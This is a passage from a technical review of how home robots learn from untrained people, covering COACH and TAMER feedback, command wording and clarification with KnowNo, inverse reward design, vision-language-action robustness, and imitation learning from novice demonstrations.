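| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had been bad tended to praise the step, while those whose dog had been alright or good tended to criticise it. The bad-dog group's difference from each of the other two groups was statistically significant, but the difference between those two was not. Opinions also varied a good deal within each group. In the bad-dog group, the mean was well below the median because some participants gave low scores even though the dog had improved.

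This is evidence from real users that feedback can be policy-dependent, but the experiment was very different from teaching a robot at home. The dog followed a script and did not learn. The researchers also told people whether the dog was bad, alright or good, which may have encouraged them to judge it against that label. An owner has to form her own impression of how her robot usually behaves, and may get it wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues do not state in their text how many people took part.

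### Measuring an action against the robot's habits

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage. Let π be the robot's current policy, with π(s, a) the probability that the robot takes action a in state s. Qπ(s, a) is the total future reward, discounted by γ, that the robot can expect if it takes action a now and follows its usual policy afterwards. Vπ(s) is what it can expect if it follows its usual policy from the start, so it is the average of the Q values weighted by how often the robot takes each action. The advantage is the difference between them:

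Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

A positive advantage means that the action was better than what the robot usually does there.

In this example, the robot at the edge of the rug has three routes to the basket, with invented values: 2 for crossing the middle, 6 for clipping the corner and 10 for going round. It takes its usual route 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If it usually crosses the middle, the average value, V, is 0.9·2 + 0.05·6 + 0.05·10 = 2.6, and the advantage of clipping the corner is 6 − 2.6 = +3.4. The table gives the other cases.

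| Usual route | V | Advantage of crossing the middle | Advantage of clipping the corner | Advantage of going round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the middle | 2.6 | −0.6 | +3.4 | +7.4 |
| Clips the corner | 6.0 | −4.0 | 0 | +4.0 |
| Goes round | 9.4 | −7.4 | −3.4 | +0.6 |

People praise the robot for clipping the corner at first, then criticize it for doing so as it improves, though the value of the route never changes. The owner in the rug example made the same switch between her first and second weeks. People also praise the robot less and less for going round as this becomes normal, which would explain why they fall silent when a learner behaves well. Animal trainers use both patterns deliberately. They praise a rough attempt, raise the standard once the animal can reliably do that much, and stop giving treats for things it always does.

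The virtual-dog scores only partly match the formula. An alright dog that does what it always does has an advantage of about zero, yet people gave it an average score of −18.3. Under the formula, a good dog that slips back to the alright route should have scored lower than that, but it did not. People may have been combining two standards, one based on the dog's past behavior and one based on the instruction to reach the yellow square as fast as possible. Participants in the TOSS survey mixed progress and correctness in a similar way. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that feedback depends on the policy than that feedback equals the advantage.

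### Learning from the advantage with COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method on this idea and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In ordinary actor-critic learning, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. COACH leaves out the critic and puts the person's feedback in its place. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, each piece of feedback f changes them by

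Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move θ to make action a more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, criticism moves it the opposite way, and α sets the size of the step. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps actions from getting more weight just because they come up more often.

Suppose the robot usually crosses the middle of the rug but this time clips the corner, and its owner gives +3.4. With a step size of 0.1 and a common kind of policy, which turns a preference score for each action into probabilities, that feedback raises the chance of clipping the corner from 5% to about 9% and lowers the chance of crossing the middle from 90% to about 85%. If she later gives −3.4 for clipping the corner, the robot will do it less often. COACH uses each piece of feedback to adjust the robot's current policy, so it doesn't have to reconcile new feedback with what she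 gave last week.

If people give the advantage as feedback, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. People can't do this exactly, because they would have to see inside the robot to know its policy. MacGlashan and colleagues accept that in practice people estimate the policy from what the robot does. One common mistake doesn't prevent convergence, because the result also holds for feedback of the form Q(s, a) − v(s), where v(s) can be any number that is the same for all the actions in that situation. If an owner overrates her robot, and so marks everything it does at the edge of the rug two points too low, her error cancels out on average. The probabilities of the actions must add up to 1, so pushing them all down equally leaves them unchanged.

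The error does not cancel if the owner is harsher about some routes than others, or if she comments only on mistakes. Even when it does cancel, this takes many comments. COACH also can't learn from a "no" alone which other route the owner wants. When the owner in the rug example began to scold the robot for clipping the corner, COACH would have made the other two routes more likely, including the one across the middle. She would still have had to comment on those routes before the robot could tell which one she wanted.

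### COACH and TAMER on a real robot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH and TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The trainer, one of the paper's co-authors, used a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. The comparison therefore tested the methods with an expert rather than an untrained user.

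The TurtleBot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. The trainer taught three of them directly: following a pink ball; backing away from the ball when it was near and turning away when it was far; and approaching the ball from a distance but retreating when close. The trainer built the other two up from parts. To make the robot go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, the trainer taught it about each object separately, then put out both. To make it drive to the cylinder, the trainer taught it to follow the ball, used the ball to lure it to the cylinder, and gave feedback of +4 when it arrived. Afterwards, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

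TAMER learned only the three behaviours that the trainer taught directly. It tended to forget earlier lessons when it learned new ones, so the trainer had to repeat feedback. This forgetting sent the robot off course when it had to alternate between ball and cylinder. The lure also failed, as the researchers expected, because TAMER could not apply one reward to the long series of actions that had brought the robot to the cylinder.

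They then set up a case in which praise made TAMER unlearn what it was praised for. The robot had to stay still whenever the ball was present and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay still by giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added together into one large score. Next, the trainer taught it to drive forward for the cylinder alone. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for staying still, and it then drove forward.

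For example, suppose TAMER predicted an approval of 5 for staying, after all those rapid rewards, and 3 for driving forward. A single +1 for staying is below the predicted 5, so the prediction drops, perhaps to 2.5, and driving forward now has the higher prediction. Under COACH, any positive reward makes the action more likely, and a larger reward has a larger effect.

At home, an owner who is delighted the first time her robot puts the magazine in the rack may say "good, good, very good!", and a month later just "good". TAMER would treat the calmer praise as a lower rating. But the researchers designed this case to expose that weakness, and they also designed COACH. They describe the TurtleBot results as qualitative. They had also set up the robot's vision by hand to detect the colours of the ball and the cylinder, which nobody can do in advance for the objects in a stranger's living room.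 Untrained users took part only in the virtual-dog experiment, where the dog wasn't learning, so neither experiment measured how well COACH learns from such users.

### Evidence since 2025

Recent work mostly builds on the virtual-dog result without repeating the experiment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods in which the reward changes during learning, accepts MacGlashan and colleagues' finding and agrees that the advantage represents such feedback better than a reward does. It says the same might be true of other signals people give.

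*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that this is true of physical corrections. The researchers asked 60 people from a university community to each supervise a robot arm through 64 attempts at placing coloured shapes in matching holes, and to push the arm whenever they thought it needed help. The arm headed for the right hole in 75% of attempts for half of the participants, and in 25% for the other half. The researchers told everyone that the robot was learning from them, though it was following planned paths.

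Wang and colleagues found that people more often let the incompetent robot make mistakes they should have corrected, and more often corrected the competent robot when it was about to succeed. They had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot and miss some of its mistakes, and interfere needlessly with the incompetent one. People were also more sensitive to poor movements by the competent robot, as long as it moved efficiently or made its goal obvious. This fits the idea that people expect more of a learner that usually does well. But fatigue might explain part of it, since the incompetent robot needed help in 48 of the 64 attempts and the competent one in only 16. Either way, the result is a problem for a robot that treats silence as approval, because people more often stayed silent about mistakes when the robot was making more of them.

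In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) looked for shifting standards in a larger set of real feedback. Fifty people had watched software agents learn three video games, for five or ten minutes each, while scoring them continuously. Ji and Chen used an image-recognition network to find moments when an agent behaved in similar ways, and plotted the scores. In two of the games, the same person gave similar behaviour very different scores. The pattern was weaker in the third, a bowling game with shorter rounds. They conclude that early on, people reward an agent for trying, but later they expect it to reach the goal.

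That is plausible, but their plots show only that the scores varied, not that they became stricter over time. Lapses of attention would also make the scores vary, as would differences that mattered to the person but that the image network did not capture, such as whether the agent was heading towards the treasure or had just missed it. Ji and Chen's remedy does not depend on which explanation is right. They compare a person's scores only within the same five seconds, assuming that her standard barely changes in that time.

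The teacher's standard may also be out of date. Dallas and colleagues point out that a robot can update its policy continuously while its teacher notices nothing until the change is big enough to see. An owner might therefore keep praising a robot for clipping the corner of the rug, because that improves on last week's route, even though its current policy already takes it around the rug nine times out of ten.

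## Spoken commands that are vague, varied or wrong

Many of the people who trained Sophie to bake tried to give it instructions with a slider that could only send rewards. An owner can instruct a robot better by speaking to it, but a spoken command can still go wrong in four ways.

A person instructing a home robot may use a different word from the one it learned, such as "hot plate" when its training data always used "stove". She may leave out a detail, such as which bowl to put in the microwave when there are two on the counter and one is metal. She may assume something false about the room or the robot, and send it to fetch scissors from a drawer that has none. Or she may give a clear command that the robot can carry out but that doesn't describe what she wants. "Get everything off the floor" includes the rug and her grandson's half-finished jigsaw, when she only meant the toys.

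The robot needs to translate the unfamiliar word, work out or ask for the missing detail, and report that the drawer has no scissors. The jigsaw is the hardest case because nothing about the command looks wrong.

### The vocabulary problem

Software designers faced the problem of varied wording long before home robots were sold. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas related to computer applications. In every area, two people favoured the same word less than 20% of the time. A program that accepted only its designer's favourite word would therefore reject more than four out of five first attempts by new users.

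Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, puts the chance that two people choose the same word for a command at 7% to 18%, and lists nine words that people might try when they want to remove a file, including "kill", "lose" and "trash". According to Brennan, Furnas and colleagues found that accepting even 20 synonyms for a command raised the chance of a match to only about 80%. People also use the same word for different commands. In an application with 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time. At home, one person might say "clear the table" to mean taking the plates away, and another might mean putting the newspapers in the bin.

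Brennan's research suggests that repeated conversation with the same partner could reduce the variation. People in different conversations chose the same term for a common object only 10% of the time, but two people who keep discussing an object settle on a name for it. In her experiments with Herbert Clark, pairs of people matched picture cards without seeing each other. When the set contained several fish, they needed a longer name, such as "the rainbow fish". When only one fish remained, "the fish" would have been enough, but speakers still used exactly the same longer name about half the time. They were more likely to go back to "the fish" with a new partner.

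People also pick up words from computers. Brennan and her colleagues had students question a database while a hidden person produced the computer's answers. When a student said "college" and the spoken answer used "school" without comment, the student adopted the computer's word 58% of the time. When the computer asked whether by "college" the student meant "school", the figure was 88%. A home robot could therefore make its owner's commands more regular by always using the words it understands best. This might not work as well today. One explanation Brennan mentions is that people copy a computer's terms because they expect it to be inflexible, and an owner whose robot chats fluently has less reason to expect that.

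### Do commands become more regular with practice?

Marge, Bonial and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Variation of Natural Human Commands to a Robot*, recorded how people's commands changed over about an hour. Ten participants, eight of them with no experience of robotics research, directed a small wheeled robot through rooms in another building. They had a map, still photographs and a list of the robot's capabilities, but no live video or example commands. Two hidden experimenters acted as the robot's software, one typing its replies and the other driving. If a participant said only "move forward", the experimenter typing the replies asked how far, and explained that the participant could give a distance or name an object to move to.

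The participants gave between 58 and 126 instructions each. The researchers counted everything a person said before the robot responded as one instruction. Instructions averaged eight words, and the longest had 60. People described movements by referring to measurements ("move forward 3 feet") or landmarks ("move to the table"). Measurements made up 73% of these references during training, 70% in the first main task and 64% in the second.

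By this measure, commands became less regular as people gained experience, because the mix of the two styles became more even. Marge and colleagues suggest that participants grew more comfortable with the robot and began to talk to it more as they would to a person. But only six of the ten participants used landmarks in a larger share of their commands in the second task than in the first, and three used them in a smaller share. The tasks also had different starting points and search targets, so the rooms may explain part of the change. The researchers did not measure whether participants' words became more alike.

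The robot's replies also affected what people said. When it didn't recognise the name of an object, some participants ignored its request for another description and went back to giving distances. Marge and colleagues suggest that participants may also have had trouble recognising objects from the angle of the robot's photographs, and so described them in other ways. One called a calendar "the item on the right on the wall". An owner's commands in her first week may therefore be a poor guide to what she will say in her second month, especially if the robot has failed to recognise some of her words.

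Clear commands can also leave details open. A follow-up to this research, *Towards Preference Learning for Autonomous Ground Robot Navigation Tasks* (2020), notes that a single command can allow many different paths. The path the person has in mind depends on the surroundings, the earlier conversation and individual preference.

### When the robot should ask

People leave out details even when a robot depends on them for directions. In *Robots Ask the Way* (2026), 20 participants each looked at 50 pictures of situations and told a robot where to go. Their answers were often roughly right but lacked precise places or times. With directions in this style, the robot found its target 72% of the time, compared with 78% when a language model gave more detailed ones. Results with the human directions varied more, so the real difference could be smaller or larger than six points.

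When a command leaves something out, a robot can guess or ask. A robot that asks about everything saves its owner little work, but one that never asks may put a metal bowl in the microwave. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when to ask. A language model reads the command and a written description of the scene, then proposes four possible next actions. KnowNo adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives to each option's letter becomes that option's score.

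Language models can be confident and wrong, so KnowNo doesn't take the scores at face value. It calibrates them using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any model's scores into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one. Engineers first collect N example scenes with commands and mark the right action in each. For every example they calculate

κ = 1 − f(right action)

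where f is the model's score, so κ is large when the model gave the right action a low score. They then choose an acceptable failure rate, ε, sort the values of κ from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. If that value is q, the robot will keep every action that scores at least 1 − q. It acts if exactly one action remains and asks for help otherwise.

With 99 examples and a failure rate of 15%, the position is 100 × 0.85 = 85. If the 85th value of κ is 0.75, the cut-off is 0.25. Suppose the owner says "put the magazine away", and the model gives three candidates these scores, made up for this example, and gives the others zero.

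| Candidate action | Score | At least 0.25? |
|---|---|---|
| Put it in the rack | 0.55 | Yes |
| Put it in the drawer | 0.32 | Yes |
| Put it in the recycling bin | 0.13 | No |

Two candidates remain, so the robot asks whether she means the rack or the drawer. If the scores had been 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, it would have chosen the rack without asking. An owner who accepted only a 5% failure rate would be asked more questions, because the cut-off would be lower. With a cut-off of perhaps 0.10, all three candidates in the table would remain.

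### What KnowNo guarantees

In new scenes of the same kind as the examples, the right action is guaranteed to be among those the robot keeps at least 85% of the time. If the owner always picks the right one when asked, the robot will choose correctly at least that often. An unlucky set of examples could still produce a bad cut-off, so Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and adjusted the calculation to make the guarantee hold for 99% of sets of that size.

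KnowNo stays reliable even when the language model's scores are poor, but the robot asks for help more often, which makes it more annoying. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, KnowNo still met its target of 85%. It asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% when it used Google's PaLM 2.

The 85% is an average over all requests, though, so a robot could meet it while handling every cup correctly and most magazines wrongly. The guarantee also holds only if the examples resemble the home, so a robot calibrated in an office kitchen has no guarantee in a family's living room. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could gather examples from its own user, who would tell it what she meant. Labelling 400 examples took them between an hour and a half and four hours, which is a lot to ask of someone who wants a robot to save time.

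The guarantee also applies only to the choice of action. It assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly, that its arm can carry out the action, and that the person answers accurately. The first two assumptions sometimes failed in the researchers' kitchen test, where a real robot had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in 76%. The third is doubtful for untrained users. An owner may misunderstand the question, or say "the first one" because she is on the phone, and any mistakes she makes add to the 15%.

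Asking helped, since the kitchen robot completed only 51% of tasks without it. A simpler rule, which added up the model's scores without calibrating them, produced the right plan as often as KnowNo but asked in 81% of trials instead of 67%. These rates come from 2023 language models and commands that the researchers made ambiguous on purpose, so they don't show how often a robot would need to ask in 2026.

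### When the command is not the goal

A robot will ask for clarification only if it is uncertain what a command means. A language model might put nearly all its probability on the obvious meaning of "Get everything off the floor", which leaves the robot little reason to ask. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, gives the robot a reason to be uncertain.

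They designed it for engineers who write reward functions. An engineer chooses a reward function that leads to good behaviour in the situations she is thinking of, and may not have considered how it will work elsewhere. The robot should therefore treat the stated reward function as evidence about the one she intended, and not as the goal itself. The same reasoning can apply to a spoken command c. For each possible goal g, the robot calculates

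P(g | c) ∝ P(c | g, E) · P(g)

where P(g) is how likely the goal was before she spoke, and E is the situation she had in mind. In the original method, a stated reward function is likely under a given goal if following it in E would serve that goal well.

Suppose the owner gives her command while toys and socks are lying around. She may want a bare floor, or she may only want the clutter gone, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. Both goals require the same work in the room as she sees it, so she would be equally likely to use those words for either, and the probabilities stay at 0.5.

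An hour later, a half-finished jigsaw is on the floor. Suppose moving it is worth +1 if she wants a bare floor and −5 if she doesn't, and leaving it is worth 0. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the expected value of moving it is 0.5·1 + 0.5·(−5) = −2, so the robot should leave the jigsaw alone or ask about it. A robot that took the command as its goal would have put the jigsaw in the basket.

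The robot could have learned more from the command if the jigsaw had been there when the owner spoke, because she would probably have said so if she wanted to keep it. If she would use those words with probability 0.9 when she wants a bare floor and 0.1 when she wants to keep the jigsaw, the probability that she wants a bare floor rises to 0.9. The expected value of moving the jigsaw is then 0.9·1 + 0.1·(−5) = +0.4, so the robot moves it.

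That would be a mistake if she hadn't noticed the jigsaw. The calculation depends on a feedback model, which is an assumption about how a person's goal produces what she says. Here the model assumes that she had looked at the whole floor. The robot must also consider her real goal as a possibility. If it never considers that someone might want to keep a jigsaw on the floor, no amount of evidence will lead it to that answer.

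### Rewording a command in 2025 and 2026

Earlier robots needed a lot of help to understand ordinary sentences. *Interactive Learning and its Role in Pervasive Robotics*, by Matuszek, Fox and colleagues, describes a system that learned to translate English route directions into a formal language for controlling robots. About 25 non-experts supplied the directions, and experts then annotated them. A simulated robot followed 92.4% of one-sentence routes but only 62.5% of routes that averaged five sentences, because one misread phrase could put it permanently off course. The test sentences were new combinations of phrases from the non-experts' directions, so the system encountered little unfamiliar wording.

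Large language models have removed most of the need for that annotation, and they can identify a hot plate as a kind of stove. Vision-language-action models are built from similar networks, but they can still fail when a command is reworded. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tested two of them, π0 and π0.5, in simulation. π0.5 succeeded every time with "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". In another comparison, "fire up the stove" always worked, while the more ordinary "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0's success rate by 19 percentage points and π0.5's by 56. Even changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" changed the success rate by 44 points.

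Watts and Cui were looking for pairs like these, so the examples show how large the effect can be, not how often an owner would run into it. They also did not correct for the number of comparisons, and they estimate that chance alone would produce about 21 significant results among the 426 pairs they tried with π0.5. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop from 100% to 2%, but it may explain some of the smaller drops.

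Their survey gives a better idea of what untrained users would experience. They showed 37 acquaintances, aged 11 to 85, videos of tasks and asked how they would request each one from an eight-year-old, an adult and a robot. The answers contained 363 different phrases. π0 succeeded in 23.0% of trials with these phrases and in 36.1% with the benchmark's standard wording. The comparison is rough because each of the 12 tasks had only one standard command. This version of π0 had already been given extra training on reworded commands, the usual remedy for sensitivity to wording.

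Many of the failures had little to do with the robot's physical skill. With standard wording, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks with objects whose names weren't in its training data than on tasks with familiar names. When Watts and Cui searched for the best wording for each task, the difference shrank to three points. An owner who tells her robot to put the soda on the dish may conclude from its failure that it can't do the job, even though it could have if she had said "pepsi" and "plate".

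*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested several vision-language-action models in simulation and found that rewording the instructions made little difference to most of them, whereas moving the camera or changing the robot's starting position could cut success from 95% to below 30%. Further tests suggested that rewording had little effect because the models tended to ignore the instructions altogether. If a scene contains one obvious task, a robot can often succeed by doing that task whatever its owner says.

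Results for π0.5 suggest that wording can affect a model's success on some tasks but not others. On tasks from its final stage of training, deliberately convoluted wording reduced success from 97% to 47%. On other tasks, success was about 50% whether the wording was standard, natural or convoluted. Watts and Cui suggest that the model uses language only where its training taught it to. An owner who says "wipe the table" and sees the robot pick up the cloth therefore can't be sure that it used her words. To check, she would have to ask for something less obvious, such as putting the cloth in the sink.

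Researchers are trying several remedies. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık describes training a reward model on reworded instructions and on videos paired with the wrong instruction. Those mismatched pairs count as zero progress, so the model can't score them correctly unless it uses the words. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) reports that robots handle synonyms better if training for movement doesn't overwrite what the original network had learned about language.

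Watts and Cui change the command and leave the robot's network as it is. They scored thousands of phrases, and a language model condensed the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish". Another language model then rewrites each command according to the rules before the robot moves. When Claude did the rewriting, π0's success on the survey phrases rose from 23% to roughly 28%. For π0.5, a similar procedure raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks from its final training and made no difference on others. Rewriting a command took about 12 seconds with Claude and about four with a small model running locally. So far the method has worked only in simulation, and it can't restore a detail the owner left out.

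### Commands that are impossible to follow

A robot can also fail by trying to obey a faulty command. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight vision-language-action models in simulation with commands that contradicted themselves, named an absent object, described the scene wrongly or asked for something physically impossible. They built 1,413 such commands from ordinary tasks and compared each model's responses to them with its responses to commands that made sense.

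Faulty commands lowered the models' success rate on the original task by at least 17.3 percentage points, and by as much as 56.2 for a model called OpenVLA. Even when they failed, the models often seemed to be attempting that task. In cases where a model succeeded with the sensible command and failed with the faulty one, Hou and colleagues found that the robot often still moved towards the original object, and that its first 20 movements tended to resemble those of a normal attempt. They call this failed persistence. At home, a robot told to bring a blue mug from a shelf without one might reach for the bowl it usually fetches and drop it. Its owner, seeing only that it had brought nothing, might assume that it had noticed the mug was missing.

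Telling the models to check the command first, and to stop if something was wrong, did not reliably help. Some did worse on sensible commands when given this instruction. Hou and colleagues judged the models only by their movements, because the test didn't require a spoken or written refusal. They make no claim about whether a model had detected the problem internally.

A missing object is harder to recognise when the robot has to go and look for it. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests commands that send a robot to a particular room for something that isn't there. The robot has to reach the room, search it and report that the object is not found. The scoring counts all three steps, because a robot that gave up at the door could correctly report the object missing without having looked for it. Existing methods often stopped too early. The researchers did better with a system that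 used one method to reach the room and then used language and vision-language models to direct the search.

### "I forgot my medicine"

Some current systems no longer need a vision-language-action model to interpret the owner's words. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's Astra, a general vision-language model, controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid by choosing from a library of skills, such as walking to a place, picking up an object and opening a drawer. The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen, saved images of it and built a simulated copy.

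A person then said, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" and asked the robot to throw out "the bad carton." The person didn't say where the medicine was, and the robot couldn't see it from where it stood. HomeBody found the right drawer in its saved images, opened it, handed over the medicine and then threw away the carton, all without training in that kitchen. KnowNo worked from a written description of the objects in front of the robot, so its options wouldn't have included a drawer across the room unless somebody had added it.

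This was a demonstration in one kitchen, so it shows that a robot can handle such a request but not how reliably. The robot got only one of the missing details, the location, from its memory. If the drawer had held two people's pills, images of the kitchen might not have shown whose were whose, and the robot would have needed to ask. A 15% failure rate may be tolerable for magazines, but an owner would want a much lower rate for medicine and would have to put up with more questions to get it.

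## Demonstrations and corrections by untrained people

An owner may wipe a table well without being able to say how hard she presses or when she turns her wrist. She can still show the robot how to do it and step in when the robot makes a mistake. Researchers call learning from such examples imitation learning. Chernova and Thomaz note in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (2014) that a teacher usually can't demonstrate every situation the robot will meet, so the robot has to generalise from the ones she does show.

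The simplest method, behaviour cloning, works like fitting a curve to points. Each moment of a demonstration gives a situation s and the action a that the person took in it. The program adjusts the policy π to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (π(sᵢ) − aᵢ)²

The sum measures only how far the robot's action is from the person's action in the same situation. It doesn't account for the goal or what happens next.

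### Two safe routes that average into a collision

Suppose a vase stands in the middle of the hall. The owner guides the robot past it ten times, steering 30 degrees to the left on five trips and 30 degrees to the right on the other five. She never touches the vase. If a is the robot's steering angle, with left as negative, the average squared error is

½(a + 30)² + ½(a − 30)² = a² + 900

The error is smallest when a is 0, which steers the robot straight into the vase. The error there is 900, compared with 1,800 for each safe route. A hundred more trips with the same split would not change the result. If she had gone right six times out of ten, the robot would steer 6 degrees to the right and probably still hit the vase.

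Each of her demonstrations is correct, but the robot collides because it averages them. It would avoid the collision if it could observe why she chose each side. For example, if she goes left whenever the door on the right is open, and the camera shows the door, the robot can learn when to take each route.

A policy can also avoid the collision by learning how likely each action is. Many robots now do this with a diffusion model. During training, the program adds random noise to a demonstrated angle, and a network learns to estimate the original angle from the noisy version. To act, the robot starts from a random angle and uses the network to remove the noise in small steps.

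If the angle is 5 degrees to the right partway through this process, the best estimate of the original depends on how much noise remains. When the noise is still large, typically about 30 degrees, the original could easily have been either route, and the best estimate is about 5 degrees right. When the noise has shrunk to about 10 degrees, the right-hand route is 20 times as likely as the left-hand one, and the best estimate is about 27 degrees right. The robot therefore ends up close to one of the two routes, depending on the angle it started from. Flow models, which π0 from the previous section uses, get a similar result by learning to move random starting values towards demonstrated actions.

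Inconsistent demonstrations still cause problems. Ten trips split evenly between two routes give the robot only five examples of each. The robot may also pick the left route and then, half a second later, the right one, so designers usually make it carry out a short sequence of movements before it chooses again. A policy that copies the whole range of a person's behaviour also copies her accidents. If she had knocked the vase on two of the ten trips, the robot would knock it about a fifth of the time.

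### What untrained people demonstrate

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, collected demonstrations from 40 passers-by in the lobby of a university building. They excluded anyone familiar with robots. Participants had up to three minutes to practise moving a robot arm with a game controller, and then one attempt to take a jar of topping from a shelf and pour it on ice cream.

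Thirty-four of the 40 succeeded, in very different ways. Some of this variety came from the task, since the four toppings stood in different places, but people also experimented. Fourteen gently shook the jar to check that the gripper was holding it, and 17 poured out a little topping to test their aim. One person, who had gripped the jar badly, moved the arm back to the start and did the whole task again. These are sensible things to do with an unfamiliar machine, but behaviour cloning copies tests along with necessary steps, so the robot may learn to shake every jar it picks up.

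Pauses cause a different problem. Suppose the owner stops the arm above a magazine for three seconds while she thinks. At ten samples a second, the robot records about 30 examples of staying still and one of moving on, all in the same situation. A policy trained to minimize squared error averages these examples, so it moves at about one thirty-first of her normal speed. A diffusion policy samples from them instead, so it would have a 1-in-31 chance of moving at each step and would reproduce the pause, waiting about three seconds on average.

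An example can also be ambiguous. If an owner puts a red brick in the nearest basket, the robot can't tell whether the rule concerns bricks, red things or the nearest basket. If she picks up cups by the handle on Monday and by the rim on Tuesday, the robot has fewer examples of each grip and may try to combine them. The robot may also face a situation she never showed it. If she is careful never to let a cup tilt, the robot has no example of what to do once one has tilted. A small error then takes the robot further from anything it has seen, which makes a larger error more likely.

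Demonstrating a task with one's own hand while wearing a device that records the movement is easier than steering a robot arm, but the robot may be unable to copy the movement. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) uses a model of the robot's dynamics to estimate whether the robot could perform each motion. The method uses this estimate to guide the person and to train the robot's policy. The researchers tested it with 15 people on two tasks.

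### Five sessions with a Pepper robot

People may get better at demonstrating without any instruction. In *How Non-experts Kinesthetically Teach a Robot over Multiple Sessions* (Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2024), 28 university students taught Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, by guiding its arm. In each of five sessions, they used a sponge in its hand to clear small objects from two boards on a table and wipe marks off a whiteboard. No experimenter was in the room. Seven students had programmed a robot before, but none had used a humanoid.

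On average, the students cleaned 78.5% of the area in the first session and 91.2% in the fifth, and they took less time. The researchers sorted them into three groups by how they did on the harder table tasks. Nine did well from the start, 15 improved, and four did poorly throughout. None of those four averaged more than 67.5% on the table tasks in any session. They mostly used one hand and rarely held the robot's upper arm, although moving the upper arm lets the sponge reach further. The 15 who improved used both hands more often over time.

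The students who did best changed their grip most often, so frequent changes of method aren't always a sign of a bad teacher. But these changes can still produce bad training data. An owner who finds a better way to hold the arm in the third session has already recorded two sessions of demonstrations with the old grip, and the robot needs some basis for giving the newer ones more weight.

Pepper did not learn from the students' demonstrations. At the end of each session it performed one of three prepared cleaning routines, which a hidden experimenter chose to match how well the student had done. The study therefore measured how much of the surface people cleaned, which may differ from how useful their demonstrations would be to a learning robot. The students were also aged 18 to 31 and did the task in a laboratory. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home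 Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment closer to real use, in which people who care for older adults will teach two robot arms over three visits to a research house. They will get automated feedback, and some will also be trained beforehand.

### Does a less skilled demonstrator produce a worse policy?

To find out, researchers have to train robots on demonstrations from people of different ability. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) made an early comparison. Six people remotely operated simulated robot arms, and each gave 50 demonstrations of each task. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. The researchers trained separate policies on each pair's 100 demonstrations, and others on demonstrations from a mixture of pairs. The table shows how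 often two kinds of policy succeeded at moving a drinks can to a bin and at fitting a square nut over a rod. The plain policy used only the current situation, while the other also had a memory of recent ones.

| Demonstrators | Can, plain | Can, with memory | Nut, plain | Nut, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Adequate | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
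| Experienced | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Inexperienced and experienced | 76.0% | 100.0% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Skill mattered most for the nut, which requires precision. But the last row shows that poor demonstrations don't always do harm. When the inexperienced pair's examples were added to the experienced pair's, the plain policy's success with the nut fell by 12 points, while the success of the policy with memory rose by about 7. Memory may help because people act partly on what they have just done, so the same arm position can lead to different next moves. Each group had only two people, so some of the differences may come from their individual habits.

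The demonstrator's skill still matters with modern diffusion policies. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026), 18 novices and four experts put a mug in a box using a simulated robot hand that copied their own hand movements. Everyone first practised for at least ten minutes and until they had succeeded 20 times. The six novices who saw the hand in its normal form, as the experts did, succeeded in 53% of trials, and the experts in 90%. These novices also moved the wrist about 30% further than the experts, and the smoothness of their movements varied more from one trial to the next.

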